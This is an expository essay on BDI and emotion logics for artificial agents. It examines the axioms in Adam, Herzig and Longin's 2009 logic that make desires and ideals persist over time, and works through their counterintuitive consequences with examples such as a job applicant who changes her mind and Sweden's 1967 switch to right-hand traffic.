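# Persistence of Desires and Ideals over Time in Agent Logics, and Whether Motivational States Should Be Stable

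## Background: how agent logics describe desires, ideals and time

An agent logic is a formal language for describing what an agent believes, wants and does, with rules for drawing conclusions from those descriptions. The agent may be a person or a computer program. Philosophers use these logics to make theories of the mind precise, and computer scientists use them to specify how an artificial agent should behave. Some agent logics include the assumption that whatever an agent finds desirable now will remain desirable to it forever, and that ideals, such as laws and moral rules, last in the same way. How sensible this assumption is depends on which attitude it concerns and how the logic represents that attitude.

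In *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009) built a logic of emotions for artificial agents. They argue that a formal definition, even a debatable one, is at least unambiguous, and that a proof can reveal consequences or contradictions that nobody had noticed in the informal theory. In the handbook chapter *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) mention a more practical hope, that engineers will one day verify the agents they build against the principles of such a logic, but they set aside how this could be done.

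### Attitudes as sets of possible worlds

The construction starts from a set of possible worlds, each of them a complete way things might be at a moment. Every attitude has an accessibility relation, which links a world w to the worlds that fit the attitude as it stands in w. B_i(w) is the set of worlds compatible with what agent i believes in w, D_i(w) the set compatible with what i finds desirable, and I(w) the set of ideal worlds. The last has no index because ideals belong to a society and not to one agent. Three operators then get their meaning:

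- Bel_i φ ("i believes that φ") is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world in B_i(w).
- Des_i φ ("φ is desirable for i") is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world in D_i(w).
- Idl φ ("ideally, φ") is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world in I(w).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants a cup of tea. Suppose there are three worlds, one where she has tea with milk, one where she has tea without milk, and one where she has no tea. If D_Nora(w) consists of the two worlds with tea, then tea is desirable for her because she has it in both. Neither milk nor its absence is desirable for her, because only one of the two worlds has milk. She is indifferent to milk, and the logic distinguishes this indifference (¬Des_i φ) from aversion (Des_i ¬φ).

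Because a desirable proposition must hold at every accessible world, the conjunction of two desirable propositions is also desirable, and so is anything that follows logically from either. Adam and colleagues concede a well-known counterexample, in which a man finds it desirable to marry Ann and desirable to marry Beth but does not find bigamy desirable. They accept this distortion for the sake of simplicity. A logician can avoid it by replacing the accessibility relation with a neighbourhood function, which lists the propositions the agent desires at each world. Meyer and colleagues describe a system of this kind by the logicians Semmling and Wansing, in which the man can desire each marriage without desiring to marry both women.

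Two further principles matter for what follows. The first is consistency, which modal logicians call axiom D:

Des_i φ → ¬Des_i ¬φ

Idl φ → ¬Idl ¬φ

In terms of worlds, the axiom requires that D_i(w) and I(w) are never empty. No world makes both φ and its negation true, so the two cannot both hold in every world of a non-empty set. If the set were empty, every proposition would count as desirable, because no world in the set would make it false.

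But people do seem to want and not want the same thing. Someone whose friend dies after a long and painful illness may grieve at the death and also be glad of it. Adam and colleagues deal with this by attaching desirability to the consequences of an event, not to the event itself. The loss of the friend is undesirable, the end of the suffering is desirable, and the death itself is neither. For ideals, they argue that laws, morals and habits are "in principle coherent". This is a generous view of law and custom, and the model cannot represent a person caught between two conflicting obligations. Not every agent logic adopts axiom D for desire. For example, KARO, a logic of action, knowledge and motivation that Meyer helped to develop, puts no special constraint on the desire relation.

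The other principle is introspection, meaning that agents are aware of their own attitudes:

Des_i φ → Bel_i Des_i φ

¬Des_i φ → Bel_i ¬Des_i φ

An agent who finds something desirable believes that she does, and an agent who does not find it desirable believes that she does not. In the model, this means that D_i is the same set at w and at every world compatible with i's beliefs at w. Together with the consistency of belief, this condition rules out hidden desires and mistakes about one's own desires, which is a strong idealisation. Belief obeys the same two rules, but ideals do not, so an agent can be ignorant of the law or wrong about it.

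### Desires, goals, intentions and ideals

Philosophers often use "desire" for any motivational state. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* explains that a desire, in this sense, functions to make the world fit the mind, while a belief functions to make the mind fit the world. Agent logics need finer distinctions because motivational states differ in how firmly people hold them and in where they come from.

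According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring something about. If Nora wants tea, for example, she is disposed to put the kettle on, even while something more pressing keeps her at her desk. She may have many such desires and act on few of them.

A goal is a desire that meets some further conditions. In KARO, φ is a goal if it is desired, not yet true and realisable. "Realisable" means that the agent has the ability and the opportunity to carry out some sequence of actions that ends in φ. Learning to swim is a goal in this sense for someone who cannot swim, would like to, and has a pool and a free evening. Other authors also count maintenance goals, which concern keeping something that is already true. In the lecture slides *Individual and Collective Intentionality*,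 Herzig and Lorini (2009) make the same distinction for intentions, using becoming rich as an example of achievement and staying alive as an example of maintenance.

An intention adds commitment. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a man who in autumn desires to see Paris in the spring. If the desire is important enough and he thinks the trip feasible, he forms an intention to go, at first without dates or means of transport. Over the winter he settles on a weekend, chooses the train over the plane and books a hotel, none of which the desire alone required. He could not simply act on his desires as they came because, as Herzig and Lorini point out, desires may conflict, some are impossible to satisfy, the world changes, and nobody has time to replan at every moment. Intentions therefore have to be consistent and fairly stable, and much of the literature consists of rules for when an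 agent may drop one.

Ideals come from outside the agent, from what Adam and colleagues describe as rules that some authority imposes more or less strongly. Examples are driving on the right side of the road and helping somebody in distress. Ideals and desires can differ, as when a child would rather stay at home although, ideally, children go to school. An ideal that an agent has adopted as her own is called an internalised ideal, written Idl_i φ. A convinced vegetarian, for example, has an internalised ideal about eating meat. The 2009 logic defines Idl_i φ as Bel_i Idl φ, the belief that φ is ideal. Its designers admit that this definition is too simple, since an agent can know a rule and not care about it.

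Desires can be occurrent or dispositional, and confusing the two causes problems when reasoning about time. An occurrent desire is currently active and ends when the agent gets what she wanted. For example, a walker's wish for sunshine on a rainy day ends when the sun comes out. A dispositional desire is a standing one. A mother wants her children to be healthy whether they are ill or well, even when she is asleep and not thinking of them.

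Des_i has to be an operator for dispositional desire because joy is defined as believing that something is true while finding it desirable. If things stopped being desirable once an agent had them, the agent could not feel joy about anything it already had. In KARO, by contrast, a goal ends by definition as soon as it comes true.

### Belief-desire-intention logics and the logic of emotions

Logics that combine these attitudes are called BDI logics, for belief, desire and intention. They are based on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that beliefs and desires alone do not explain how people with limited time plan ahead, and that intention is a separate state. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned his theory into a logic, but they defined intention in terms of belief, preference, action and time, even though Bratman had denied that it could be reduced in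 this way. At about the same time, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff treated belief, goal and intention as separate primitives.

Most computer scientists who model emotions have worked from the theory of the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, usually abbreviated OCC. It explains emotions by how a person appraises a situation, and divides twenty-two emotion types into three branches. People appraise events by whether the consequences are desirable, actions by whether they conform to norms and standards, and objects by whether they are appealing. The second edition of *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (Ortony, Clore and Collins, 2022) refines the model and still starts from a three-way classification.

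Adam and colleagues define twenty of the twenty-two, leaving out love and hate because these would need a richer logic that can refer to objects. Intentions play no part in what triggers an emotion on this theory, so the logic has no operator for them. It does need desirability, for the emotions about events:

- Joy_i φ = Bel_i φ ∧ Des_i φ
- Distress_i φ = Bel_i φ ∧ Des_i ¬φ
- Hope_i φ = Expect_i φ ∧ Des_i φ

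Here Expect_i φ means that i thinks φ more probable than not but is not certain of it. A driver who runs out of petrol on the motorway is distressed because he believes he has run out and the opposite is desirable for him. Hope need not concern the future, since one can hope that an email has already arrived.

The definition of distress also shows why Cohen and Levesque's preference operator could not replace Des_i. They choose an agent's preferred worlds from the worlds the agent believes possible, so an agent who believes φ also prefers φ. If preferences are consistent, no agent could then be distressed about anything, so desirability has to be independent of belief.

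Pride and shame depend on ideals. An agent is proud of an action and its result φ if she believes that she has just done it, that doing it with that result was beforehand ideal by her own standards, that she had thought the result unlikely, and that φ is now true. For example, a woman who jumps into the water and saves a drowning child is proud of the rescue, but under this definition she would not be if she had thought it easy. Shame has the same conditions, except that the action violates the agent's ideals, as when a rich woman is ashamed of stealing clothes from an exclusive boutique.

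Adam and colleagues define every emotion using a desire or an ideal, so an agent with neither can feel no emotion. They state this as a theorem and note that it agrees with the psychologist Richard Lazarus's view that only what bears on a person's well-being can move her. But every agent in their logic has some desires, because logical truths are true in all worlds and so count as desirable. The theorem therefore makes sense only for desires about things that could be either true or false. Meyer and colleagues think the 2009 definitions confuse the state of being joyful with the event that triggers joy, since belief plus desire seems to them to describe only the state.

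### Adding time

The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced the standard operators for time around 1960. In the version that Adam and colleagues use, they read as follows:

- G φ: φ is true now and at every later moment.
- H φ: φ is true now and was true at every earlier moment.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later moment.
- P φ: φ is true now or was true at some earlier moment.

F φ is equivalent to ¬G¬φ, and P φ to ¬H¬φ. The usual semantics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) leaves out the present, so G φ concerns only later moments. Including the present adds the axioms G φ → φ and H φ → φ, and makes "P Des_i φ" true of someone who began to want φ only at this moment. Two further axioms connect past and future. φ → G P φ means that what is true now will always have been true at some time, and φ → H F φ means that what is true now was always going to be true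 at some time.

Time in this logic is linear, so each world lies on a single sequence of moments, called a history. The future is open only in the agent's beliefs, because she may consider several worlds possible, each with a different future. Rao and Georgeff instead let time branch, with the branches representing options actually open to the agent.

The order of the operators matters. Des_i G φ means that i now finds it desirable for φ to hold from now on. G Des_i φ means that from now on i will find φ desirable. A smoker who has just quit may find it desirable never to smoke again, and still long for a cigarette next month. The persistence of desires concerns G Des_i φ, and no principle so far connects it with the desire the agent has today. D_i(w) is the set of desirable worlds at one moment, and the next moment has its own set, which could be the same, slightly different, or the reverse.

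Deriving an emotion that spans time requires an assumption about whether the desire persists. Adam and colleagues define satisfaction as believing that one once expected φ, believing φ now, and finding φ desirable now. If a woman hopes on Monday to get a job and learns on Friday that she has it, her hope supplies the expectation and Friday's news supplies the belief. But the definition also requires that she want the job on Friday, and we know only that she wanted it on Monday. If she stopped wanting it on Wednesday, she is not satisfied. Proving that she is satisfied requires a premise that the desire has lasted, either for this woman and this job or, as in the 2009 logic, through an axiom covering every desire of every agent.

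## Writing axioms that make desires and ideals persist

Adam and colleagues supply the missing premise with four axioms, two for desires and two for ideals:

- Des_i φ → G Des_i φ
- ¬Des_i φ → G ¬Des_i φ
- Idl φ → G Idl φ
- ¬Idl φ → G ¬Idl φ

The two axioms without negation signs are positive persistence axioms. They say that if agent i finds φ desirable now, i will find it desirable at every later moment, and that whatever is ideal now will stay ideal. The two with negation signs are negative persistence axioms. They say that whatever i does not find desirable now, i will never find desirable, and the same holds for ideals. The converse implications already hold because G includes the present. For example, G Des_i φ → Des_i φ is an instance of G φ → φ.

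Each pair of axioms corresponds to a frame constraint, a condition on the possible-worlds model:

- SC15: if w′ is w itself or a later moment on the same history, then D_i(w′) = D_i(w).
- SC16: if w′ is w itself or a later moment on the same history, then I(w′) = I(w).

So each agent has a single set of desirable worlds throughout a history, and society has a single set of ideal worlds. Two agents can still want different things, and the same agent can want different things in different histories.

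### What each axiom allows on its own

SC15 equates two sets, so it combines two inclusions. The positive axiom corresponds to D_i(w′) ⊆ D_i(w), which means that no new world may enter the set of desirable worlds as time passes. If φ is desirable at w, it is true at every world in D_i(w), and therefore at every world in the subset D_i(w′), so it is still desirable at w′. If a new world v did enter, a proposition true at exactly the worlds in D_i(w) would be desirable at w but false at v, and so no longer desirable at w′, which would break the axiom. By the same reasoning, the negative axiom corresponds to D_i(w) ⊆ D_i(w′), which means that no world may leave the set.

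When the set of desirable worlds shrinks, an agent desires more propositions, because fewer worlds are left in which a proposition could be false. So under the positive axiom alone, an agent can gain desires but never lose any. Nora, who wants tea and is indifferent to milk, has two desirable worlds, tea with milk and tea without. She can lose the world without milk and come to want milk in her tea, but she can't gain a world without tea, so she can never stop wanting tea. Under the negative axiom alone, she can gain a world without tea and stop wanting tea, but she can't lose the world without milk, so she can never come to want milk. With both axioms, she always wants tea and is always indifferent to milk.

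Ideals are like the laws a legislature passes. Under the positive axiom alone, the legislature could pass new laws but never repeal one. No new law could contradict an old one, because the set of ideal worlds is never empty. The negative axiom alone would let the legislature repeal laws but not pass any, and the two axioms together would prevent both.

The negative axiom also constrains the past. If something was not desirable to the agent at an earlier moment, it cannot be desirable to her now, so whatever she wants now she has wanted at every earlier moment of the history:

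Des_i φ → H Des_i φ

The persistence axioms do not determine what agents believe about ideals, so a driver can still internalise a traffic rule that has been in force all along. But persistence does make such beliefs hard to lose. If the driver believes that φ is ideal, she also believes that it will be ideal after any action. The logic has a "no forgetting" axiom, by which an agent who expects something to hold after an action believes it after the action, provided she had not thought the action impossible. Her internalised ideal therefore survives every action she had not ruled out. If an action she thought impossible occurs, she must revise her beliefs and may give up the ideal.

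### From past hope to present satisfaction

The woman who hoped on Monday for a job and got it on Friday can now be proved satisfied. The proof depends on a result that Adam and colleagues call Lemma 1:

Bel_i P Des_i φ → Des_i φ

An agent who believes that she once desired φ, or desires it now, does desire it now. The derivation has seven steps:

1. Des_i φ → G Des_i φ. This is the positive persistence axiom.
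2. P Des_i φ → P G Des_i φ. If she wanted the job at some moment, then it was true at that moment that she would want it from then on.
3. P G Des_i φ → Des_i φ. Whatever was true from some past moment onwards is true now. This follows from the axiom φ → H F φ by contraposition.
4. P Des_i φ → Des_i φ, from steps 2 and 3.
5. Bel_i P Des_i φ → Bel_i Des_i φ. Agents in this logic believe every theorem and every consequence of their beliefs, so they can apply step 4 themselves.
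6. Bel_i Des_i φ → Des_i φ. If she did not want the job, she would by introspection believe that she did not, and her beliefs are consistent.
7. Bel_i P Des_i φ → Des_i φ, from steps 5 and 6.

Combining persistence with perfect introspection has the peculiar result that a belief about having once wanted something cannot be wrong, although one would expect such a belief to be fallible. Suppose someone remembers wanting to be a dancer as a child. By the lemma she wants to be a dancer now, and by the negative axiom she wanted it all along, so her memory must be correct.

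The lemma leads to the first theorem in the article:

(Bel_i P Hope_i φ ∧ (Bel_i φ ∨ Bel_i ¬φ)) → (Satisfaction_i φ ∨ Disappointment_i ¬φ)

In words, an agent who remembers hoping for φ, and now firmly believes either that φ is true or that it is false, is either satisfied or disappointed. The woman remembers expecting and wanting the job, and the lemma implies that she still wants it, as satisfaction requires. If she believes on Friday that she has the job, she meets all three conditions for satisfaction. If she believes that she does not have it, she is disappointed by definition, because she once expected the job and still wants it.

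A parallel theorem covers fear. Someone who remembers fearing φ, and now knows whether φ is true, feels either relief or that her fear has come true. The article's formula swaps φ and ¬φ, giving Relief_i φ ∨ FearConfirmed_i ¬φ. The conclusion should be Relief_i ¬φ ∨ FearConfirmed_i φ, because someone who feared dismissal is relieved at not losing her job.

### Being happy for someone else

The other theorem that needs persistence concerns emotions about what happens to other people. Fred learns that his friend Mary has won a thousand dollars. Adam and colleagues define his being happy for her by three conditions:

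HappyFor_i,j φ = Bel_i φ ∧ Bel_i Des_j φ ∧ Des_i Bel_j φ

Fred believes that she has won, believes that winning is desirable for her, and finds it desirable that she should believe she has won. This definition leaves open whether Mary will ever find out. A stronger version adds that Fred thinks it probable that she will, Prob_i F Bel_j φ, where Prob_i means "i thinks it more likely than not that". From this stronger version, the theorem derives that Fred thinks Mary will probably feel joy:

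HappyFor′_i,j φ → Prob_i F Joy_j φ

Mary feels joy only if she believes that she has won and finds winning desirable at the same moment. Fred expects the belief to come later, perhaps when she opens a letter next week, but his belief about her desires is about today. Because desires persist, his belief that she wants the money now leads him to believe that she will want it at every later moment. He thinks it probable that at one of those moments she will believe she has won, so he thinks it probable that the belief and the desire will coincide. By the same argument, someone who resents another's good luck expects the other to feel joy, and someone who is sorry for another, or gloats over him, expects him to feel distress.

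This proof applies the persistence axiom to Mary's desires from Fred's point of view. Every agent believes every theorem of the logic, so an axiom that makes Mary's desires persist also makes Fred certain that they will. A designer who wanted an agent to be able to wonder whether its user will change her mind would have to give up the axiom.

The same example shows a problem with the negative axiom. Adam and colleagues represent friendship by extra assumptions that hold at all times, such as "if Fred believes that Mary wants to win, then he finds it desirable that she should believe she has won". Suppose that on Monday Fred does not know whether Mary cares about money, and on Tuesday he learns that she does. From then on, he finds it desirable that she should hear of her prize. By the negative axiom, he must have found this desirable on Monday too, before he had the belief his desire depends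 on.

### Axioms that no proof uses

Of the fourteen theorems in the article, only these two have proofs that cite persistence, and both cite the positive axiom for desires. No proof in the appendix cites a negative persistence axiom or either of the axioms for ideals. As far as the published theorems are concerned, one could drop SC16 and replace SC15 with the inclusion D_i(w′) ⊆ D_i(w), which would let agents acquire new desires.

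Pride does not require ideals to persist, even though it, like shame, depends on ideals and looks back at an earlier action. The definition of pride places the ideal in the past, at the moment before the action. One theorem derives pride from an earlier fear. An examination candidate who has little chance of passing fears failure, and if passing is an ideal of his and he then passes, he is proud. Once he has passed, he only has to believe that passing was an ideal of his when he sat the examination, whether or not it still is.

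The negative axiom could be useful in a case that Adam and colleagues describe but do not formalise correctly, in which a person feels ashamed on discovering that something she did was wrong, though she did not know this at the time. Their formula excludes her because it requires her to have believed beforehand that the action was contrary to an ideal. One could require instead that the action was in fact contrary to an ideal and that she believes this now. The negative axiom would then let her infer from what she learns is ideal today that it was also ideal when she acted. This inference may be sensible for a moral rule, but it is clearly wrong for a law passed after she acted.

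### The reasons for assuming persistence

Adam and colleagues introduce SC15 "for the sake of simplicity" and give three reasons for it. One is that it shortens theorems and proofs, which would otherwise have to state each persistence hypothesis explicitly. For the satisfaction theorem, the missing hypothesis could be this:

Bel_i (P Des_i φ → Des_i φ)

The proof works without any persistence axiom if we add the premise that the agent believes that if she ever wanted φ, she wants it now. For the theorem about Fred and Mary, it is enough to add that Fred believes Des_j φ → G Des_j φ. A persistence axiom therefore replaces one premise in each of two theorems. It is more useful to somebody building an agent, who would otherwise have to specify for each desire whether it lasts.

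They also want to disregard the influence of emotions on desires, so their logic describes how beliefs and desires trigger emotions but not the reverse. If disappointment could make the unsuccessful applicant decide that she never wanted the job, desires would have to change when emotions did. Adam and Longin had already relaxed the constraint in 2007 to model this kind of coping.

The remaining reason is realism. Adam and colleagues concede that the constraint is too strong in general, but think it "quite realistic for rather short time intervals like a small dialog". They defend SC16 similarly, saying that their logic does not deal with how ideals change and that it is reasonable to treat ideals as stable for a given interval. The axioms mention no interval, since G covers the whole future. But the frame constraints allow a history to have a last moment, so a designer can make each history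 as long as one conversation, and "henceforth" then means "until the conversation ends". This is a good defence for a chatbot responding to what a user said two minutes ago. It covers fewer of the article's own examples, because people who apply for a job or expect to be dismissed often wait for weeks and may well change their minds in that time.

Adam and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that joy and satisfaction can last forever in their logic. They attribute this to the lack of degrees of intensity, without which an emotion cannot fade. The persistence of desires also contributes. Joy requires only a belief and a desire, so if the desire can never end, the joy lasts as long as the belief does.

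### Other logics of emotion and mental states

Gluz and Jaques (2017), in *A Probabilistic Formalization of the Appraisal for the OCC Event-Based Emotions*, give emotions an intensity. Joy in their logic requires the agent to believe that the event happened immediately before, so it does not last indefinitely. An agent's goals must be consistent at each moment, but no constraint connects the goals of one moment with those of the next. Instead, following Cohen and Levesque, they define a persistent goal as one that the agent keeps until it believes the goal has come true or is impossible. Every emotion in their system requires the agent to have a persistent goal, or an intention based on one, at the time of the emotion.

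They calculate an event's desirability by multiplying the strength of a goal by how much the event raises the agent's estimated chance of achieving it. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot has a goal of cleaning with a strength of 80. It estimates its chance of being able to clean at 1.0 if it finds dirt and 0.3 if it does not, so finding dirt has a desirability of 80 × 0.7 = 56. The threshold for joy is 50, so the robot feels joy with an intensity of 6. If the goal's strength fell to 70, the desirability would be 49 and the robot would feel no joy, even though it still had the goal. An event can also become less desirable if the robot's estimates change while the strength of its goal stays the same. The 2009 logic cannot express either change, because its desires have no strength and Adam and colleagues do not address how goals relate to desirability.

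Gluz and Jaques do not need a desire to persist from Monday to Friday, because they calculate satisfaction from the hope that the agent has at that moment. But they calculate confirmed fear in the same way, from present fear, which requires the agent to believe that the event will happen next. If these definitions are taken literally, a student whose fear of a low mark has come true must believe both that the mark has just arrived and that it is about to arrive. An agent can also have a persistent goal only while it believes that the goal has not yet come true, so the persistent goal of getting the job ends when the agent gets it. Their definition of joy therefore works better for progress towards a goal than for reaching it. Adam and colleagues avoid both problems by letting desires persist after they are satisfied and by referring explicitly to past expectations.

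In *A formal model of emotion triggers* (2012), Bas Steunebrink, Mehdi Dastani and John-Jules Meyer separate the conditions for emotions from the theory of goals. They first state the conditions semi-formally, then express the main psychological notions in a logic of belief and action, and only then add a BDI framework with achievement goals. They work in stages so that others can replace one formalism without starting again. A designer could therefore keep their account of what triggers an emotion and revise the rules for how goals change over time. An axiom of permanent persistence would suit achievement goals poorly, because once such a goal is reached there is nothing left to achieve.

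Cao (2025), in *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, adds belief, preference and intention to CTL, a logic of branching time that computer scientists use to verify programs. The logic does not include emotions, and none of its axioms makes a preference, desire or intention persist from one moment to the next. Only one axiom connects time with motivation: an agent who intends φ prefers φ, believes that φ is false now, and believes that it may become true. This axiom restricts the agent's current beliefs about the future but does not determine what the agent will want later.

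Cao defines desire as preferring φ while believing that it is false. An axiom that desires persist would then be absurd, because an agent who desired φ would have to believe forever that φ was false, and could never learn that she had got what she wanted. The 2009 definition of satisfaction, which combines desiring φ with believing φ, would also fail under Cao's definition. Only the underlying preference could sensibly persist, and in CTL one would write this as P_a φ → AG P_a φ, where P_a means "agent a prefers" and AG means "at every state on every path from here".

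Cao proves that his logic is sound, complete and decidable without any such axiom, and gives an algorithm for checking whether a formula is true in a given model. A designer could therefore describe a particular agent as a model and use the formula to test whether its preferences persist, instead of assuming that every agent's preferences do.

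## Checking what the axioms imply for an agent who changes its mind

The logic of Adam and colleagues cannot represent the following ordinary sequence of events. On Monday, Ann wants a job she has applied for and thinks she will probably get it. On Wednesday, she hears that the job involves working most weekends, and she stops wanting it. On Friday, the firm turns her down, and she is not sorry.

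Let j mean "the firm gives Ann the job in this round of hiring", a statement that has the same truth value on all three days. In the notation of the logic, the week looks like this:

- Monday: Expect_a j ∧ Des_a j, which is the definition of Hope_a j.
- Wednesday: ¬Des_a j.
- Friday: Bel_a ¬j ∧ ¬Des_a j.

By the positive persistence axiom, if Ann desires the job on Monday, then G Des_a j holds, so she must still find the job desirable on Wednesday. No model contains a history on which she wants the job on Monday but not on Wednesday. The positive axiom alone rules this out, so dropping the negative axiom would not help. The same contradiction arises if Ann comes to dislike the idea of the job, because by axiom D an agent who finds ¬j desirable does not find j desirable.

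Suppose that a programmer leaves Wednesday out, and records only that Ann remembers Monday's hope and knows about Friday's refusal. The theorem that leads from hope to satisfaction or disappointment then applies:

(Bel_a P Hope_a j ∧ Bel_a ¬j) → Disappointment_a ¬j

Another theorem in the article derives distress from disappointment. A program that reasons this way about a user called Ann will offer her sympathy she does not need. It can avoid this only by recording that on Friday she does not want the job, but the axioms then imply, also wrongly, that she never wanted it. Ann believes every theorem of the logic, so she must also believe that she never wanted the job, and cannot remember having hoped for it.

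### Consequences for any agent

None of the following consequences appears in the article, but each follows from its axioms in a few lines. To begin with, an agent who desires something at one moment of a history desires it at every moment:

P Des_i φ ↔ Des_i φ

F Des_i φ ↔ Des_i φ

The proof of Lemma 1 includes the step P Des_i φ → Des_i φ, and the contrapositive of the negative axiom is F Des_i φ → Des_i φ. The converses also hold, because P and F include the present. The second formula implies that if a woman takes up gardening at sixty and wants a greenhouse, she already wanted one at six.

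It also follows that anyone who thinks she will probably want something wants it already:

1. F Des_i φ → Des_i φ, from the negative axiom.
2. Prob_i F Des_i φ → Prob_i Des_i φ. Whatever follows logically from something probable is also probable.
3. Prob_i Des_i φ → Des_i φ. If she did not want φ, she would by introspection be certain that she did not, and could not also think it probable that she did.
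4. Prob_i F Des_i φ → Des_i φ, from steps 2 and 3.

If a student of seventeen thinks it even possible that she will want children at thirty, the axioms imply that she wants them now. If she does not want them now, she is certain that she does not, and by the negative axiom she is also certain that she never will. No agent in this logic can be unsure of what she will want in the future. An agent who wants to take a trip is sure that she will still want to when the day comes, whereas real people pay extra for refundable tickets because they may change their minds.

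By Lemma 1, the woman who remembers wanting to be a dancer cannot be mistaken. She could not have forgotten it either:

P Des_i φ ↔ Bel_i P Des_i φ

If the agent ever wanted to dance, she wants to now and is aware of it, so she believes that she has wanted to at some time. Human memory is less reliable. In *Reconstructing memory for emotions*, Levine (1997) asked 227 supporters of Ross Perot to rate their feelings, including hope, after he abruptly withdrew from the American presidential race in July 1992. After the November election, 147 supporters recalled how they had felt, and their memories were systematically distorted. Levine studied emotions, not desires, but hope in the 2009 logic consists of an expectation and a desire. An agent in the logic can misremember a past expectation, at least after a surprise has forced her to revise her beliefs, but she can't misremember a past desire.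 Any error about a past hope must therefore be about how likely she thought the outcome was.

Wanting something at one time and its opposite at another is a contradiction:

Des_i φ → G ¬Des_i ¬φ

The positive axiom makes the desire for φ permanent, and axiom D excludes a desire for ¬φ at each moment. A rule that an agent's desires must be consistent at any one time has become a rule that they must be consistent for life. Because Des_i is closed under conjunction, desires from different times also combine:

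(P Des_i φ ∧ Des_i ψ) → Des_i (φ ∧ ψ)

The bigamy problem therefore extends to a man who wanted to marry one woman at twenty and a different one at forty. The axioms imply that at both ages he wanted to be married to both women. More generally, they require at least one possible world in which everything an agent ever desires is true.

Other people's changes of mind are no easier to represent. Suppose that Ann's friend Ben believes on Monday that she wants the job. If he learns on Wednesday that she does not want it, he must conclude that she never did:

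Bel_b ¬Des_a j → Bel_b H ¬Des_a j

If he learns that Ann no longer wants the job, he will think that he misunderstood her on Monday or that she misled him. But he may have trouble learning it. On Monday he believes that she will go on wanting the job whatever anyone does, and by the "no forgetting" axiom he keeps this belief after every action that he had not thought impossible. So if Ann tells him that she no longer wants the job, and he had thought she might say so, he still believes that she wants it. He can believe her only if he had been sure that she would never say so.

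Dropping the negative axiom would remove the consequence about expected desires and allow people to take up new interests, such as gardening. The consequences about memory, opposite desires and observers would remain, because they depend only on the positive axiom.

### Desires about things that have already happened

The statement j has the same truth value all week, but many desires concern events that are first in the future and later in the past. Consider another version of the week, in which Ann never changes her mind. Let o mean "the offer arrives", which is true at only one moment. On Monday she hopes that the offer will arrive, Hope_a F o, and on Friday it does. F includes the present, so F o is true on Friday and Ann is satisfied. By Saturday the offer is in the past and she expects no other, so she believes ¬F o. But under the positive axiom she must still find F o desirable, with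 exactly the content it had on Monday. Since she remembers hoping for F o and now believes that it is false, the theorem implies that she is disappointed on Saturday, even though she got the job on Friday.

The article's examination candidate raises a similar problem. Happens_i:α φ means that agent i is about to perform action α and that φ will then be true. Here it means that he is about to sit the examination and pass. His fear of failing is Fear_i ¬Happens_i:α φ, which implies that he finds Happens_i:α φ desirable. Once he has passed and has no more examinations ahead of him, he believes ¬Happens_i:α φ, because he is not about to pass anything. He remembers expecting ¬Happens_i:α φ, and by persistence he still finds Happens_i:α φ desirable. These are the conditions for a confirmed fear. The article's theorem correctly implies that he is proud of passing, but the definitions also imply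 that his fear of failing has come true.

SC15 causes both problems because it requires D_i to be the same set of worlds on Monday and on Saturday. Each world is a moment with its own past and future, so the desirable worlds stay fixed while time passes for the agent. Adam and colleagues treat belief differently. Unless an action surprises her, every world an agent considers possible afterwards results from that action in a world she considered possible before. A designer could do the same for desire by moving each desirable world one step forward along its history. On Saturday, Ann would then find it desirable that the offer has arrived or is still on its way, and she would be pleased.

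SC15 would be easier to keep if the language were restricted so that agents could desire only statements whose truth value stays the same throughout a history, such as "The offer arrives at some time" (P o ∨ F o). This restriction is adequate for a job offer but awkward for anything people want repeatedly. Someone who likes to have lunch wants more than to have it at some time in their life, and their desire for today's lunch should not outlast the day.

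### Ideals and internalised ideals

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Adam and colleagues use driving on the right as an example of an ideal, Idl driveRight. In Sweden before the switch, driving on the left was ideal, and by axiom D driving on the right was not. The negative axiom for ideals implies that driving on the right could never become ideal. The positive axiom implies the same, because it makes driving on the left ideal permanently, and axiom D then rules out driving on the right.

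The Swedish parliament approved the switch to driving on the right in May 1963, and a large information campaign prepared drivers for it. The negative axiom implies F Idl φ → Idl φ, so a driver who believed in 1966 that driving on the right would one day be the rule would also have had to believe that it already was. She could not consistently have accepted the campaign's message and still believed that she should keep left for the time being.

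Writing the date into the law, so that drivers must keep left until that morning and right afterwards, only moves the change back to the day parliament voted in 1963. This rule could persist unchanged from then on, but it was not the law in 1955, when 83 per cent of voters in a referendum chose to stay on the left.

Internalised ideals can change, because the logic defines them as beliefs. Suppose a tourist arrives in Sweden in 1970 not knowing which side of the road people drive on. Driving on the left is ideal in some of the histories she considers possible, and driving on the right is ideal in others. A road sign then rules out the histories in which driving on the left is ideal. She now believes Idl driveRight and has thereby internalised it. She could lose this ideal if a surprise made her revise her beliefs.

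Desires cannot change in either of these ways. By introspection, an agent has the same desires in every history she considers possible as in the actual one, so she cannot learn anything new about them or correct a mistake about them. For example, an agent in this logic who becomes a convinced vegetarian still cannot lose her taste for meat.

Even for internalised ideals, the logic represents every change as a new opinion about something permanent. Bel_i Idl φ implies Bel_i H Idl φ, so the new vegetarian must believe that eating meat was always contrary to the ideal. This plausibly describes a moral conversion, but it is absurd for traffic law, because a Swede who accepted the new rule in September 1967 would have had to believe that the whole country had been driving on the wrong side in August.

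To describe people who stop caring about a rule they still know, a designer could separate adopting an ideal from knowing about it. The designer would then have to decide how long adoption lasts.

### Short conversations and deep desires

Persistence may be realistic for a short dialogue. *A simple logical framework for emotional agents* applies a related logic to one, with speech acts that trigger emotions. But G has no time limit, and if a designer imposes one by cutting each history to the length of one conversation, this shortens the past and the future for every other purpose too. In a history that ends on Monday afternoon, "the offer will arrive" is false unless the offer arrives that afternoon, so Ann cannot hope for news on Friday. In a history that begins on Friday, there is no Monday, so she cannot be satisfied or disappointed about what she hoped for then. A history long enough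 to contain both the hope and the news also contains Wednesday, so persistence still applies on that day.

It would be better to write the interval into the axiom:

(c ∧ Des_i φ) → G (c → Des_i φ)

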